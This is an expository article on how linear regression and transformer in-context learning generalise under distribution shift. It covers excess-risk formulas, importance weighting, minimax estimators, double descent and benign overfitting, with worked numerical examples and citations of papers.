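# Generalisation of linear regression and in-context learning under distribution shift: what statistical learning theory shows

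## The linear model, its risk and the kinds of distribution shift

Linear regression predicts a number, such as the price of a flat, from measurements such as its floor area and age. Each measurement gets a weight, and the prediction is the weighted sum. Statisticians choose the weights to fit a set of past cases, and the textbook theory describes how well those weights predict new cases of the same kind. Distribution shift means that the new cases are of a different kind. For example, a bank may fit its model to small flats in one city and then use it on large flats, or ten years later. The error can grow a lot or hardly at all, depending on what has changed.

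The same problem arises in large language models. A transformer, the type of neural network behind these models, can learn a task from a few worked examples in its prompt and apply it to a new case without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning. If the examples are inputs and outputs of a linear rule, the transformer is in effect doing linear regression on the data in the prompt. It learned to do this by training on many earlier prompts, which may not resemble the current one. In both settings, the linear case is simple enough that researchers can often calculate the error under shift as well as measure it.

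### The model and its estimators

Each input is a vector x of d numbers. The linear model supposes that the output is

y = xᵀβ* + ε,

where β* is a vector of d unknown coefficients, xᵀβ* is the weighted sum, and ε is noise with mean zero and variance σ², independent of x. The training data are n pairs (x, y) from a source distribution. Stack the inputs as the rows of a matrix X and the outputs in a vector Y. An estimator is any rule that turns X and Y into a guess β̂ at the coefficients.

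Least squares chooses the β̂ that minimises the sum of squared differences between Y and Xβ̂. When n is at least d and the inputs vary in all d dimensions, β̂ is unique and equals (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY. When d exceeds n, there are in general infinitely many solutions, all of which fit every training point exactly, and the least squares criterion does not distinguish between them. Ridge regression adds a penalty on length. It minimises ‖Y − Xb‖²/n + λ‖b‖² over all vectors b, where λ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty, and its solution (XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹XᵀY is always unique. The minimum-norm interpolator is the shortest vector that fits the data exactly.

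In *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) call this last estimator "ridgeless" because ridge regression approaches it as λ goes to zero. They also recall that it matters for training neural networks, because gradient descent on the squared error reaches the minimum-norm solution without an explicit penalty on the norm, provided it starts from zero and takes small enough steps. Every step adds a combination of the training inputs, so the coefficient vector stays in the subspace they span, which contains only one exact fit, the one with the smallest norm.

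### What an error in the coefficients costs

The risk of β̂ is its expected squared error on a new case from the target distribution, E_T[(y − xᵀβ̂)²]. Even the true β* has risk σ², because nobody can predict the noise. The excess risk is what remains after subtracting the risk of β*. (Usage varies: the "risk" of Hastie and colleagues is already the excess, while other papers leave the noise in.)

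How large it is depends on how the inputs vary, which the covariance matrix describes. For inputs with mean zero, this matrix is Σ = E[xxᵀ], with the variance of each measurement on the diagonal and the covariances between measurements off it. Suppose a scatter plot of flats has floor area on one axis and number of rooms on the other. Larger flats tend to have more rooms, so the points form a long, tilted cloud. Its long axis runs from small flats to big ones, and its short axis, at a right angle, runs from flats with few rooms for their size to flats with many. These two directions are the eigenvectors of Σ, and the variances along them are its eigenvalues. The list of eigenvalues is the covariance spectrum. A round cloud has two equal eigenvalues and is called isotropic, while a cloud squashed onto a line has one eigenvalue equal to zero. In d dimensions there are d perpendicular axes,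 and for any unit vector v, vᵀΣv is the variance of the inputs along v.

Write Σ_S for this matrix under the source and Σ_T under the target. Suppose that only the inputs change, while β* stays the same, and let δ = β̂ − β* be the error in the coefficients. On a new case the prediction misses by y − xᵀβ̂ = ε − xᵀδ, whose square is ε² − 2ε·xᵀδ + (xᵀδ)². Now average over the target distribution. The term ε² gives the risk of β* itself, which the excess risk leaves out. The middle term averages to zero, since the noise has mean zero and is independent of x. What remains is

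excess risk = E_T[(xᵀδ)²] = δᵀ E_T[xxᵀ] δ = (β̂ − β*)ᵀ Σ_T (β̂ − β*).

*Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) starts from this identity and assumes nothing about the target except that E_T[xxᵀ] is finite. The target inputs need not be Gaussian or have mean zero. If their mean has shifted, Σ_T is the second-moment matrix E_T[xxᵀ], and the shift counts as extra variation. Two targets with the same second moments give the same excess risk, even if they differ in other ways.

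Along the eigenvectors of Σ_T, the identity becomes a sum of squared coefficient errors, each multiplied by the target variance in its direction. Suppose that the source has variance 4 along one axis and 0.01 along the other, and that β̂ is off by 0.1 along the first and by 1 along the second. The excess risk on the source is 4 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.05. On a target with the two variances swapped, it is 0.01 × 0.01 + 4 × 1, or about 4, which is eighty times as much with the same β̂ and the same true rule. A held-out test on source data would not have revealed this problem, because the large coefficient error lies along the axis where source inputs hardly vary.

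### Bias and variance

Least squares, ridge regression and the minimum-norm interpolator are all linear in Y. Since Y is the sum of Xβ* and the noise, β̂ is the sum of the vector the estimator would return if Y were Xβ* and the vector it would return if Y were the noise alone. When we substitute this sum into the identity and average over the noise, the cross term vanishes again. The expected excess risk is then the sum of a bias, which is the excess risk that would remain without noise, and a variance, which is the expected excess risk that the noise adds through its effect on the coefficients.

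For the minimum-norm interpolator Hastie and colleagues write out both parts for a target equal to the source. Their derivation goes through unchanged with Σ_T in the place of the source covariance:

bias = (Πβ*)ᵀ Σ_T (Πβ*),  variance = (σ²/n) · Tr(Σ̂⁺ Σ_T).

Here Σ̂ = XᵀX/n is the sample covariance matrix, Σ̂⁺ is its pseudoinverse, which inverts the non-zero eigenvalues and leaves the zeros unchanged, and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Π is the projection onto the directions in which no training input has any component, so Πβ* is the part of the true coefficients that the sample gives no information about. The estimator sets that part to zero, and the resulting bias grows with the target's variance in those directions. If the training inputs span all d dimensions, Π is zero and the bias disappears for every target.

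The variance term of the excess risk depends on the ratio of target variance to source variance in each direction. With σ² = 1 and n = 100, a direction with source variance 0.01 adds 0.01 to the excess risk if the target variance is also 0.01, but adds 1 if the target variance is 1. Small source variance makes the estimated coefficient noisy, and this noise adds little risk only if the target variance is small too. In high dimensions, the variance term also depends on how many low-variance directions share the noise, which is measured by the effective rank, introduced later.

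### Changes in the inputs and changes in the rule

The identity covers covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the relation between input and output stays the same. For example, the bank moves from small flats to large ones, and the price per square metre is the same for both. Under concept shift, the relation changes. The flats are the same sizes as before, but the price per square metre has risen from 2,000 to 3,000 euros. In *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) call concept shift "regression shift" and use "joint shift" for cases where the inputs and the relation both change.

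If the target has its own coefficient vector β_T, the same algebra gives an excess risk of (β̂ − β_T)ᵀ Σ_T (β̂ − β_T). As the amount of source data grows, a consistent estimator converges to β*, and its excess risk converges to (β* − β_T)ᵀ Σ_T (β* − β_T). Patil and colleagues count this quantity as part of the irreducible error. The name is a little too strong, because an estimator that differs from β* can be closer to β_T and have a lower excess risk. For example, if the source coefficient is 2 and the target coefficient is 1, a ridge penalty that shrinks the estimate to 1.5 gives a quarter of the excess risk of a perfect source estimate. This possibility appears in their formula as a separate term that can be negative.

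When the true relation is not linear, covariate shift can cause a linear model the same difficulty as concept shift. If y = x² without noise, the best straight line has slope 1 for inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and slope 3 for inputs spread evenly between 1 and 2, even though the relation between x and y is the same. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) therefore defines its best linear approximation with respect to the target inputs.

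Concept shift is not well defined where the target produces inputs that the source never does. The support of a distribution is roughly the set of inputs it can produce, or more exactly the set of points whose every neighbourhood has positive probability. Chen and Xia (2026) point out in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that a source distribution determines the relation between x and y only on its own support. Elsewhere one can assign the source relation any values, and so make the concept shift as large or as small as one likes, without contradicting any source observation. Chen and Xia avoid this problem by matching target inputs with nearby source inputs and comparing the outputs across the matched pairs. This gives a number that one can estimate from samples, but it no longer separates covariate shift from concept shift in the ordinary sense. For example, if y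 = 2x holds in both source and target and all inputs move up by 3, the matched outputs differ by at least 6 on average, even though there is no concept shift in the ordinary sense.

Linear theory takes another way out and assumes that one coefficient vector holds everywhere. Under that assumption, being outside the support is not in itself the trouble. Consider what a new flat may look like:

- It comes from the source distribution. Then Σ_T equals Σ_S, and a held-out test estimates the risk honestly.
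- It comes from a different distribution with the same support, say one in which flats with many rooms for their size are common instead of rare. Enough source data would determine every coefficient, but a finite sample determines some of them badly.
- It has 200 square metres, while no training flat had more than 80. The source holds no evidence about such flats, and the prediction rests on the assumption that the line continues.
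- It differs in a direction that the training data never varied in. If all training flats are of the same age, then age, measured from that common value, is always zero, and every coefficient for age fits equally well.

No amount of extra data from the same source helps in the last case. A small sample causes a milder version of this problem. When n is below d, the sample misses at least d − n directions even if the source varies in all of them, but more source data can cover them.

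### Regression with the data set in the prompt

In-context learning nests this problem inside another one. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) describes an inner loop, in which a model adapts to its prompt, and an outer loop, in which training over many contexts produces this ability. Regression can represent the part of in-context learning in which a model learns a function from input–output pairs. The paper stresses that this is a narrow part of what language models do in context, which also includes following instructions, playing a role and continuing a time series.

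The standard set-up comes from Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*. For each pretraining prompt, they draw a new task vector w, the counterpart of β*, along with several inputs x and their outputs wᵀx. The prompt ends with a query, an input whose output the model has to predict, and training adjusts the transformer's weights to reduce the squared error of that prediction. Let N be the number of examples in a pretraining prompt, B the number of pretraining prompts and M the number of examples in a test prompt. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, note that ordinary least squares, applied to the prompt, would also count as an in-context learner. The transformer differs because it acquires its procedure through optimisation over prompts, which they describe as learning a learning algorithm.

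The model must now generalise both within a task, from the M examples to a new input, and across tasks, to a w that it never met in pretraining. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) separates the two in a bound on the excess risk. One term shrinks with the number of pretraining tasks, and others shrink with the number of examples per task. A further term depends only on M, so no amount of pretraining removes it. A new coefficient vector would be concept shift in plain regression, but here a new w from the same distribution is the ordinary case, and task-level shift begins when the distribution of w changes. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) studies this shift by drawing K distinct pretraining tasks from a Gaussian with covariance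 C_train and test tasks from one with covariance C_test. If K is smaller than B, some tasks recur in several prompts.

Zhang and colleagues sort the possible mismatches into three:

- Task shift: the test tasks come from a different distribution. Pretraining used task vectors spread evenly over all directions, and the test vectors all lie near one direction.
- Query shift: the query comes from a different distribution than the examples in its own prompt. In one test in *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding* (2026), the query has three times the standard deviation of the examples.
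- Covariate shift: the inputs in test prompts differ from those in pretraining prompts. The model trained on round clouds of inputs and now gets a cigar.

Query shift is the earlier covariate-shift problem within a single prompt, where the examples are the source and the query is the target. Tripling the standard deviation of the query inputs multiplies Σ_T by nine, so the excess risk of any coefficient vector fitted to the examples also grows ninefold. Covariate shift between pretraining and test prompts raises a different problem, because a transformer's weights may encode the pretraining covariance. Least squares would not have this problem, since it uses only the current prompt.

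Linear regression became the usual test case because the right answer is known. Garg and colleagues used 20-dimensional Gaussian inputs and task vectors, without noise, so least squares recovers the task vector w exactly from 20 examples and no method can beat it. Their transformer, with 9.5 million parameters, had a squared error (divided by the dimension) of 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. They also ruled out memorisation by calculating that, even with the best of the 32 million training task vectors chosen for each test prompt, the error would still be about 0.2.

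Restricting the tasks to linear ones helps theory just as much, because it allows much sharper results. The bound of Liu and colleagues holds for very general tasks, but its rates are slow. For 20 input dimensions and one output, the term for the test prompt falls as M to the power −1/21, so halving it takes about two million times as many examples. The error of Garg's transformer fell more than thirtyfold when it was given 40 examples instead of 20. For linear tasks, *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (2024) uses an exactly solvable model, a simplified transformer layer without the softmax function, to calculate how the error depends on the length of the prompt, the number of pretraining prompts and the diversity of the tasks.

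## Prediction error when samples outnumber dimensions

The best-known general answer to how much error a shift can add comes from classification. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, take a class of classifiers that sort inputs into two groups and show that every classifier h in the class satisfies

target error of h ≤ source error of h + distance between source and target + joint error.

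The source error is the share of source cases that h gets wrong. The distance is the largest gap, over all pairs of classifiers in the class, between how often the two disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs. The joint error is the lowest sum of source and target error that a single classifier in the class can reach. If the joint error is large, no classifier in the class does well on both distributions, and source data cannot lead to a good target classifier.

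The proof starts from the fact that when h gets a target case wrong, either the best joint classifier is also wrong or h disagrees with it. Their disagreement rate on the target is at most their disagreement rate on the source plus the distance. On the source, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these error rates and the distance gives the bound. Unlabelled inputs from the source and target are enough to estimate the distance, but using an estimate adds a term to the bound that shrinks as the samples grow.

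### Why the general bound predicts little

Suppose the source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the target inputs between 1 and 2. Every classifier in the class answers "yes" above some threshold, and the correct threshold is 0.5. The classifier with this threshold makes no errors on the source or the target, so the joint error is zero. But classifiers with thresholds 1 and 2 agree on every source input and disagree on every target input, so the distance is 1 and the bound allows a target error of up to 100 per cent.

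*Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022) attributes part of the bound's looseness to taking the maximum over both classifiers in the pair, although one of them, h, is known after training. Fixing h at 0.5 in the example halves the distance, but the bound still guarantees only 50 per cent accuracy for a perfect classifier.

*Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (Breitholtz and Johansson, 2023) lists 25 earlier bounds on error under domain shift and reports that none of the papers presenting them had computed a full bound's value. Breitholtz and Johansson computed four bounds for neural networks on digit images and X-rays, and all four exceeded 1, the largest possible error rate. Some became informative when part of the training data was used to choose the prior. A separate problem is that nobody can estimate the joint error without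 target labels.

For regression, *Domain Adaptation* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009) replaces the rate of disagreement with the expected loss between two predictors. With squared loss and coefficient vectors of length at most 1, the resulting distance between source and target depends only on their second moments, and equals four times the largest absolute eigenvalue of Σ_T − Σ_S. Suppose Σ_S is diagonal with variances 1 and 0.01, and Σ_T has the two variances swapped. The distance is then 3.96. The expected squared difference between the predictions of any two such vectors on this target is at most 4, so the bound rules out almost nothing. The distance also stays at 3.96 however much source data there is, while the error of least squares goes to zero as the data grows.

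### The exact risk of least squares

When the training inputs span all d dimensions, the error of least squares consists only of the variance term from the previous section, which equals σ² Tr(Σ_T (XᵀX)⁻¹).

It remains to average over the training inputs. Suppose they are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Σ_S, and write each as x = Σ_S^(1/2) z, where the entries of z are independent standard normal variables. If Z is the matrix whose rows are these vectors z, then

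(XᵀX)⁻¹ = Σ_S^(−1/2) (ZᵀZ)⁻¹ Σ_S^(−1/2).

The distribution of Z is the same in every direction, so the average of (ZᵀZ)⁻¹ is a multiple of the identity matrix, and a single diagonal entry determines the multiple. The j-th diagonal entry is 1 divided by the sum of squares that remains after regressing column j of Z on the other d − 1 columns. This sum has a chi-squared distribution with n − d + 1 degrees of freedom, and its reciprocal averages 1/(n − d − 1) if n is greater than d + 1. Hence

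expected excess risk = σ² Tr(Σ_T Σ_S⁻¹)/(n − d − 1).

If the two matrices have the same eigenvectors, the trace is the sum of the ratios of target variance to source variance along each eigenvector. Without a shift, every ratio is 1 and the trace is d.

If σ² = 1, d = 2 and n = 103, the denominator is 100. With Σ_S = diag(1, 0.01) again and no shift, the excess risk is 2/100 = 0.02. If the target covariance is diag(0.01, 1), the trace is 0.01 + 100, and the excess risk is about 1.0. With the noise included, the expected squared error is 1.02 on held-out source data and about 2.0 on the target. Reducing the target excess risk to 0.02 would take about 5,000 samples.

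The smaller source variance drives this result. The table varies it and keeps everything else the same.

| Smaller source variance | Excess risk on the source | Excess risk on the target | Samples for a target excess risk of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.1 | about 500 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 1 | about 5,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 10 | about 50,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 100 | about 500,000 |

As the source variance of the second feature approaches zero, the target risk grows without limit while the source risk stays the same. When the variance is exactly zero, the minimum-norm solution sets the second coefficient to zero, and the excess risk on the target is about the square of the coefficient's true value. If the true value is 1, this excess risk is about 1, compared with 100 when the coefficient is estimated from a source variance of 0.0001.

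A shift in the mean of the inputs affects prediction error through their second moments. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) show that when source inputs are standard normal and target inputs have mean α and variance τ² in every direction, the trace is ‖α‖² + τ²d. In two dimensions with τ = 1, moving the target mean a distance of 3 from zero raises the trace from 2 to 11.

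### How much another estimator can gain

Ge and colleagues prove that, for large samples and a correct model, no estimator can beat least squares by more than a constant factor (and, in the high-probability version of their upper bound, a logarithm), even though least squares does not use the target inputs. Their result is about maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the observed outputs most probable and is the same as least squares when the noise is Gaussian. The lower bound holds for every estimator based on source data, including those designed with full knowledge of both input distributions. For some β* in any given ball, the expected loss is at least Tr(Σ_T Σ_S⁻¹)/(50n), for unit noise and a loss of half the squared error. Σ_S limits how accurately any estimator can recover each coefficient, while Σ_T only determines how much the errors add to the loss.

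The theorem requires Σ_S to be invertible and the sample size to exceed a threshold, which rises as the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_S falls. In the Gaussian example, the threshold for the upper bound is of order d when the mean moves little and d³ when the mean shift dominates. The theorem does not require a bounded density ratio p_T(x)/p_S(x), where p_S and p_T are the densities of the source and target inputs.

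Below the threshold, other estimators can do much better than least squares. In the last row of the table, least squares has an excess risk of 100, but if β* has length at most 1, predicting zero everywhere has an excess risk of at most 1. *Near-Optimal Linear Regression under Distribution Shift* (Lei, Hu and Lee, 2021) also uses a bound on the length of β*, a known r, and assumes Gaussian noise and a Σ_T that is known or estimated from unlabelled target inputs. The paper studies the minimax linear estimator, which has the smallest excess risk for the worst such β* among estimators that are linear in Y. If the sample covariance and Σ_T have the same eigenvectors, this estimator multiplies the least squares coefficient along direction i by 1 − κ/√tᵢ, or by zero where this is negative. Here tᵢ is the target variance along that direction, and κ depends on r, the noise and the sample.

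If 100 samples have a sample covariance of exactly diag(1, 0.01), the target covariance is diag(0.01, 1), and r = σ² = 1, then κ is 0.5. The estimator halves the second coefficient and sets the first to zero. Its worst-case excess risk is 0.5, compared with 1.0 for least squares. If the second source variance is 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the estimator's worst-case excess risk is 0.99, compared with 100 for least squares.

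This estimator discards the first coefficient, even though the source determines it very well. Its worst case is β* = (0, 1), where the first coefficient is zero. Keeping the least squares estimate of that coefficient would raise the worst-case risk by 0.0001 and lower the risk at β* = (1, 0) from 0.26 to 0.25. Most practitioners would accept that trade, but the minimax criterion rules it out because it compares estimators only by their worst-case risk.

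Lei and colleagues show that when the eigenvectors coincide, or when all target inputs lie along one direction, no estimator, linear or not, can have a worst-case risk more than 20 per cent below that of their minimax estimator. If β* is random and equally likely to point in any direction, ridge regression with the right penalty is the best linear estimator on average, whatever Σ_T is. However, its worst-case risk can exceed the minimax estimator's by a factor that grows roughly as d^(1/4).

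In their simulations, with 2,000 source samples, 50 dimensions and randomly drawn coefficients, the minimax estimator nevertheless beat ridge, and the gap widened as the two spectra became more different. Given their result on averages, this advantage must come from tuning on 200 labelled target cases or from the particular draws.

For covariance matrices with different eigenvectors, their general guarantee covers only linear competitors. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Algorithms in Linear Regression under Covariate Shift*, extend it to all estimators. They assume that Σ_S and Σ_T are known and that β* lies in a known ellipsoid. When the ellipsoid is the unit ball, no estimator has a worst-case excess risk below

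max over F of Tr(Σ_T (F⁻¹ + nΣ_S/σ²)⁻¹),

where F ranges over covariance matrices with trace at most 1/π². One can read F as the covariance of a randomly drawn β*. The inverse in the formula is then the uncertainty about β* that n samples leave, and the maximum picks the F for which this uncertainty costs most on the target.

The estimators that approach this limit use preconditioning, which here means multiplying a source estimate by a matrix A. Liu and colleagues start from the unbiased estimate Σ_S⁻¹XᵀY/n and show that the worst-case excess risk after multiplication is at most

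‖(I − A)ᵀ Σ_T (I − A)‖ + (C/n) · Tr(Σ_T A Σ_S⁻¹ Aᵀ).

The double bars denote the largest eigenvalue, and C depends on the noise, the size of Σ_S and how heavy-tailed the inputs are. The term with I − A is the bias from shrinking, and the trace term is the variance. Finding the best A is a convex problem, so a computer can solve it efficiently. The lower bound is the minimum of the same expression with smaller constants, so the best A is optimal up to a constant factor if the noise level and the other constants are treated as fixed.

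Stochastic gradient descent, which updates the coefficients one sample at a time, also acts as a preconditioner. It learns the coefficients along the directions in which the source varies most and leaves the others near zero. Liu and colleagues find that it is optimal up to logarithmic factors for a range of power-law spectra, even though it uses no information about the target. Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, widens this range because it lets the method learn directions with less variance.

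The bound on the target risk can stay flat for a long time while the source risk falls steadily. Suppose the source eigenvalues are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and the first ten directions matter equally on the target. With n samples, the method learns roughly the first n^(1/3) directions, so the bound starts to fall only once n reaches about 1,000.

### When the true relation is not linear

All these results assume that the same coefficient vector is best on both distributions. This assumption fails for the noiseless relation y = x² from the previous section, because the best line depends on the input distribution, and more data does not reduce the error from using the wrong line. If the source inputs come from N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the best line is the constant 1, which has squared error 2 on the source. On target inputs from N(3, 1), the same line has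 squared error 119, while the best line, 6x − 8, has squared error 2.

Importance weighting estimates the second line using only source data. It multiplies each training point's squared error by the density ratio from above, w(x) = p_T(x)/p_S(x), so points common on the target and rare on the source count more. The weighted sum is an unbiased estimate of the target risk. In the example, w(x) = exp(3x − 4.5), which is about 0.01 at x = 0 and 90 at x = 3. With unlimited data, the weighted fit is exactly 6x − 8.

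*When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) shows that the same happens in kernel ridge regression, a form of ridge regression that can fit curves. The unweighted fit converges to the best approximation on the source inputs, while weighting by the density ratio makes it converge to the best approximation on the target inputs. If the model class contains the true function, the fit converges to that function with or without the weights.

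Estimating the weights requires only unlabelled inputs. Lei and colleagues mix source and target inputs in equal numbers, label them 0 and 1, and fit a function a(x) that predicts the label. The weight is then a(x)/(1 − a(x)). But no weighting can help where the source has no inputs. If the source covers only the interval from 0 to 1 and the target covers only the interval from 1 to 2, every source point gets weight zero.

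### What reweighting costs

Even where the supports overlap, large weights make the estimate noisy. Weighting multiplies the variance of an average of pure noise by the source average of w², which is e⁹, or about 8,100, in the example. Half of the target inputs lie above 3, but only about one in 740 source inputs does. A sample of 100 source inputs has roughly a one in eight chance of including any above 3, and the few largest inputs determine the fit.

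If the true relation is a line, weighting adds error without any benefit. Suppose y is linear in x with unit noise, and the inputs again move from N(0, 1) to N(3, 1). Counting the intercept as a second input that always equals 1, the trace is 11, and the excess risk of ordinary least squares on the target is about 11/n for large n. For weighted least squares, the large-sample formula gives 11e⁹/n, or about 89,000/n. Both methods converge to the true line, but weighted least squares needs about 8,100 times as many samples to reach the same excess risk.

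Ge and colleagues show that whenever the model is correct, the trace in their bound for weighted likelihood is never smaller than the trace in their bound for ordinary likelihood. The weighted bound also requires the density ratio to have a finite maximum, which rules out two normal distributions with the same variance and different means. For misspecified models, they prove that ordinary maximum likelihood can converge to the wrong answer and that weighting is minimax optimal in some specially constructed cases.

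Reweighting is therefore worthwhile when the model is clearly wrong on the target, the source covers the target reasonably well, and the sample is large enough for its variance to be smaller than the bias it removes. In the parabola example, the bias from using the source line adds 117 to the squared error. Even a rough correction would help, since the tangent to the parabola at 2.5, about the largest input in a source sample of 100, has a squared error of only 4.6 on the target. Gogolashvili and colleagues find that capping the weights at a well-chosen level can speed up convergence compared with using the exact weights.

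Another remedy is to improve the model by adding x² as an input. The parabola is then a linear function of the inputs, so unweighted least squares works again. With unit noise, its excess risk on N(3, 1) is about 70.5/n for large n, which is on the order of 1 with 100 samples. This remedy requires knowing or guessing which inputs are missing.

A third option is to choose a line that fits several targets acceptably rather than one target as well as possible. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, minimise the largest excess risk over a family of possible targets. For the parabola, with N(0, 1) and N(3, 1) as the two candidates, this gives the line 3x + 1, which has a squared error of 11 on both. If no density ratio between a target and the training distribution exceeds B, their method finds such a compromise from n samples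 up to an error of order B/√n, or B/n for squared loss and a convex model class. Drawing half of the training data from each candidate would make B equal to 2. More data does not remove the excess risk of 9, because no single line fits both parts of the curve well.

### Weights and exact fits

Importance weights also lose their effect when a model fits every training point exactly. A weighted sum of squares with positive weights is zero only if every residual is zero, so changing the weights does not change the set of exact fits. Gradient descent from zero still ends at the minimum-norm interpolator, because the weights only rescale each training input's contribution to a step. Tang and colleagues cite *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) for the general result that over-parameterised models converge to the same estimator with or without reweighting.

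Deep networks behave similarly in experiments. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) found that importance weights influenced classifiers early in training, but that the effect faded as training continued once the network could separate the classes. Penalising the squared size of the network's parameters restored part of the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) notes that such findings for neural networks all concern losses with exponential tails, such as cross-entropy, so they may not hold for other losses.

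A linear regression model with more dimensions than samples gives the same predictions on the target whether or not the training samples are weighted, unless training uses a ridge penalty or stops gradient descent early. Either one leaves some residuals, and the weights then determine where those residuals are small.

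## Prediction error when dimensions outnumber samples

When d exceeds n, the minimum-norm interpolator fits every training output exactly, including its noise. It sometimes predicts badly, but its excess risk is close to zero for certain covariance spectra. Under distribution shift, its error also depends on how much the target data vary in directions where the source data hardly vary.

### The peak where dimensions equal samples

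Suppose first that the inputs are Gaussian with the identity as covariance, on both source and target. When d is smaller than n, least squares has no bias, and the trace formula gives it a variance of σ²d/(n − d − 1). For d greater than n + 1, Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, give exact averages for the minimum-norm interpolator:

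bias = ‖β*‖² · (d − n)/d,  variance = σ² · n/(d − n − 1).

On average, the directions that the n inputs do not span hold a share (d − n)/d of the squared length of β*. With n = 100, σ² = 1 and ‖β*‖² = 10, the formulas give:

| Dimensions | Bias | Variance | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 110 | 0.9 | 11.1 | 12.0 |
| 150 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 5.4 |
| 200 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
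| 1,000 | 9.0 | 0.1 | 9.1 |

The excess risk peaks near d = n and then falls again. In many problems it also falls at the start, as the growing model captures more of the true relation. These two falls give the curve its name, double descent. *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) attributes the peak to the condition number of X, the ratio of its largest to its smallest non-zero singular value. When d is close to n, the training inputs usually barely vary in some direction, and fitting the noise exactly requires huge coefficients in that direction. When d is much larger than n, a much shorter coefficient vector can fit the same noise.

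In the table, however, the second descent ends at about 150 dimensions. After that, the excess risk climbs towards 10, the value for predicting zero everywhere. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against concluding from double descent that larger models always generalise better. With isotropic inputs, extra dimensions reduce the variance, but the estimator also loses more of the signal. An exact fit can predict well only if most of the signal lies in a few strong directions and the noise is absorbed in other directions.

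### Where the noise goes

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 samples whose inputs have variance 1 in 10 directions and variance 0.0001 in another 100,000. Tang and colleagues call the strong directions major and the weak ones minor. The total variance of the minor directions, W, is 10 here, which equals that of the major directions.

The part of each training input that lies in the minor directions has a squared length of about 10. The inner product of two different inputs' minor parts is typically only about 0.032, because 100,000 small products with random signs largely cancel. The minor parts are therefore almost perpendicular. If the noise in one output is 1, the interpolator can fit it by adding a tenth of that input's minor part to the coefficient vector. This changes the prediction at that input by 1 and the prediction at any other training input by about 0.0032.

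A new input is almost perpendicular to the training inputs too, so its prediction also changes by about 0.0032. Each of the 1,000 training points causes an error of about this size with a random sign, and the variances of these errors add up to about 0.01. The noise therefore hardly affects new predictions, even though the model has fitted it perfectly.

Let s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ s_d be the eigenvalues of Σ_S, where the first k belong to the major directions. By the same calculation, the minor directions contribute σ²n(s²_{k+1} + … + s²_d)/W² to the variance.

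### Effective rank and benign overfitting

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, turned this mechanism into a theorem. They use two effective ranks:

r_k = (s_{k+1} + … + s_d)/s_{k+1},

R_k = (s_{k+1} + … + s_d)²/(s²_{k+1} + … + s²_d).

Both ranks equal the number of minor directions if the minor variances are all equal, and are smaller otherwise. For example, a spectrum with one eigenvalue of 1 and 99 eigenvalues of 0.01 has 100 dimensions, but its r₀ is about 2 and its R₀ is about 3.9. Excluding the large eigenvalue gives r₁ = R₁ = 99. In general, r_k ≤ R_k ≤ r_k².

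The theorem chooses k as the smallest number for which r_k is at least a constant multiple of n. In the example r₀ is 20 and r₉ is 11, but r₁₀ is 100,000, so k is 10. If k is below a fixed fraction of n, the noise contributes an excess risk of order

σ² (k/n + n/R_k),

with matching upper and lower bounds up to constants. The term k/n is the usual cost of estimating k coefficients from n samples, and n/R_k is the cost of hiding the noise in the minor directions. For the example, the sum is 0.01 + 0.01, so the variance is about 0.02σ². If no suitable k exists, the expected excess risk is at least a constant times σ², and the overfitting does lasting damage.

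*An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (2023) interprets a large effective rank to mean that the small eigenvalues are roughly equal, so the error from overfitting spreads over many directions. Bartlett and colleagues note that the eigenvalues can be less equal if they far outnumber the samples.

Under this definition, overfitting is benign if k/n, n/R_k and r₀/n all go to zero as n grows. The condition on r₀ keeps the total variance small enough for the estimator to recover the signal, but the condition on R_k requires the eigenvalues to decay slowly. In infinitely many dimensions with a fixed covariance, hardly any spectrum satisfies both conditions. For example, eigenvalues of the form i^(−α) ln^(−β)(i + 1) allow benign overfitting only if α is exactly 1 and β exceeds 1.

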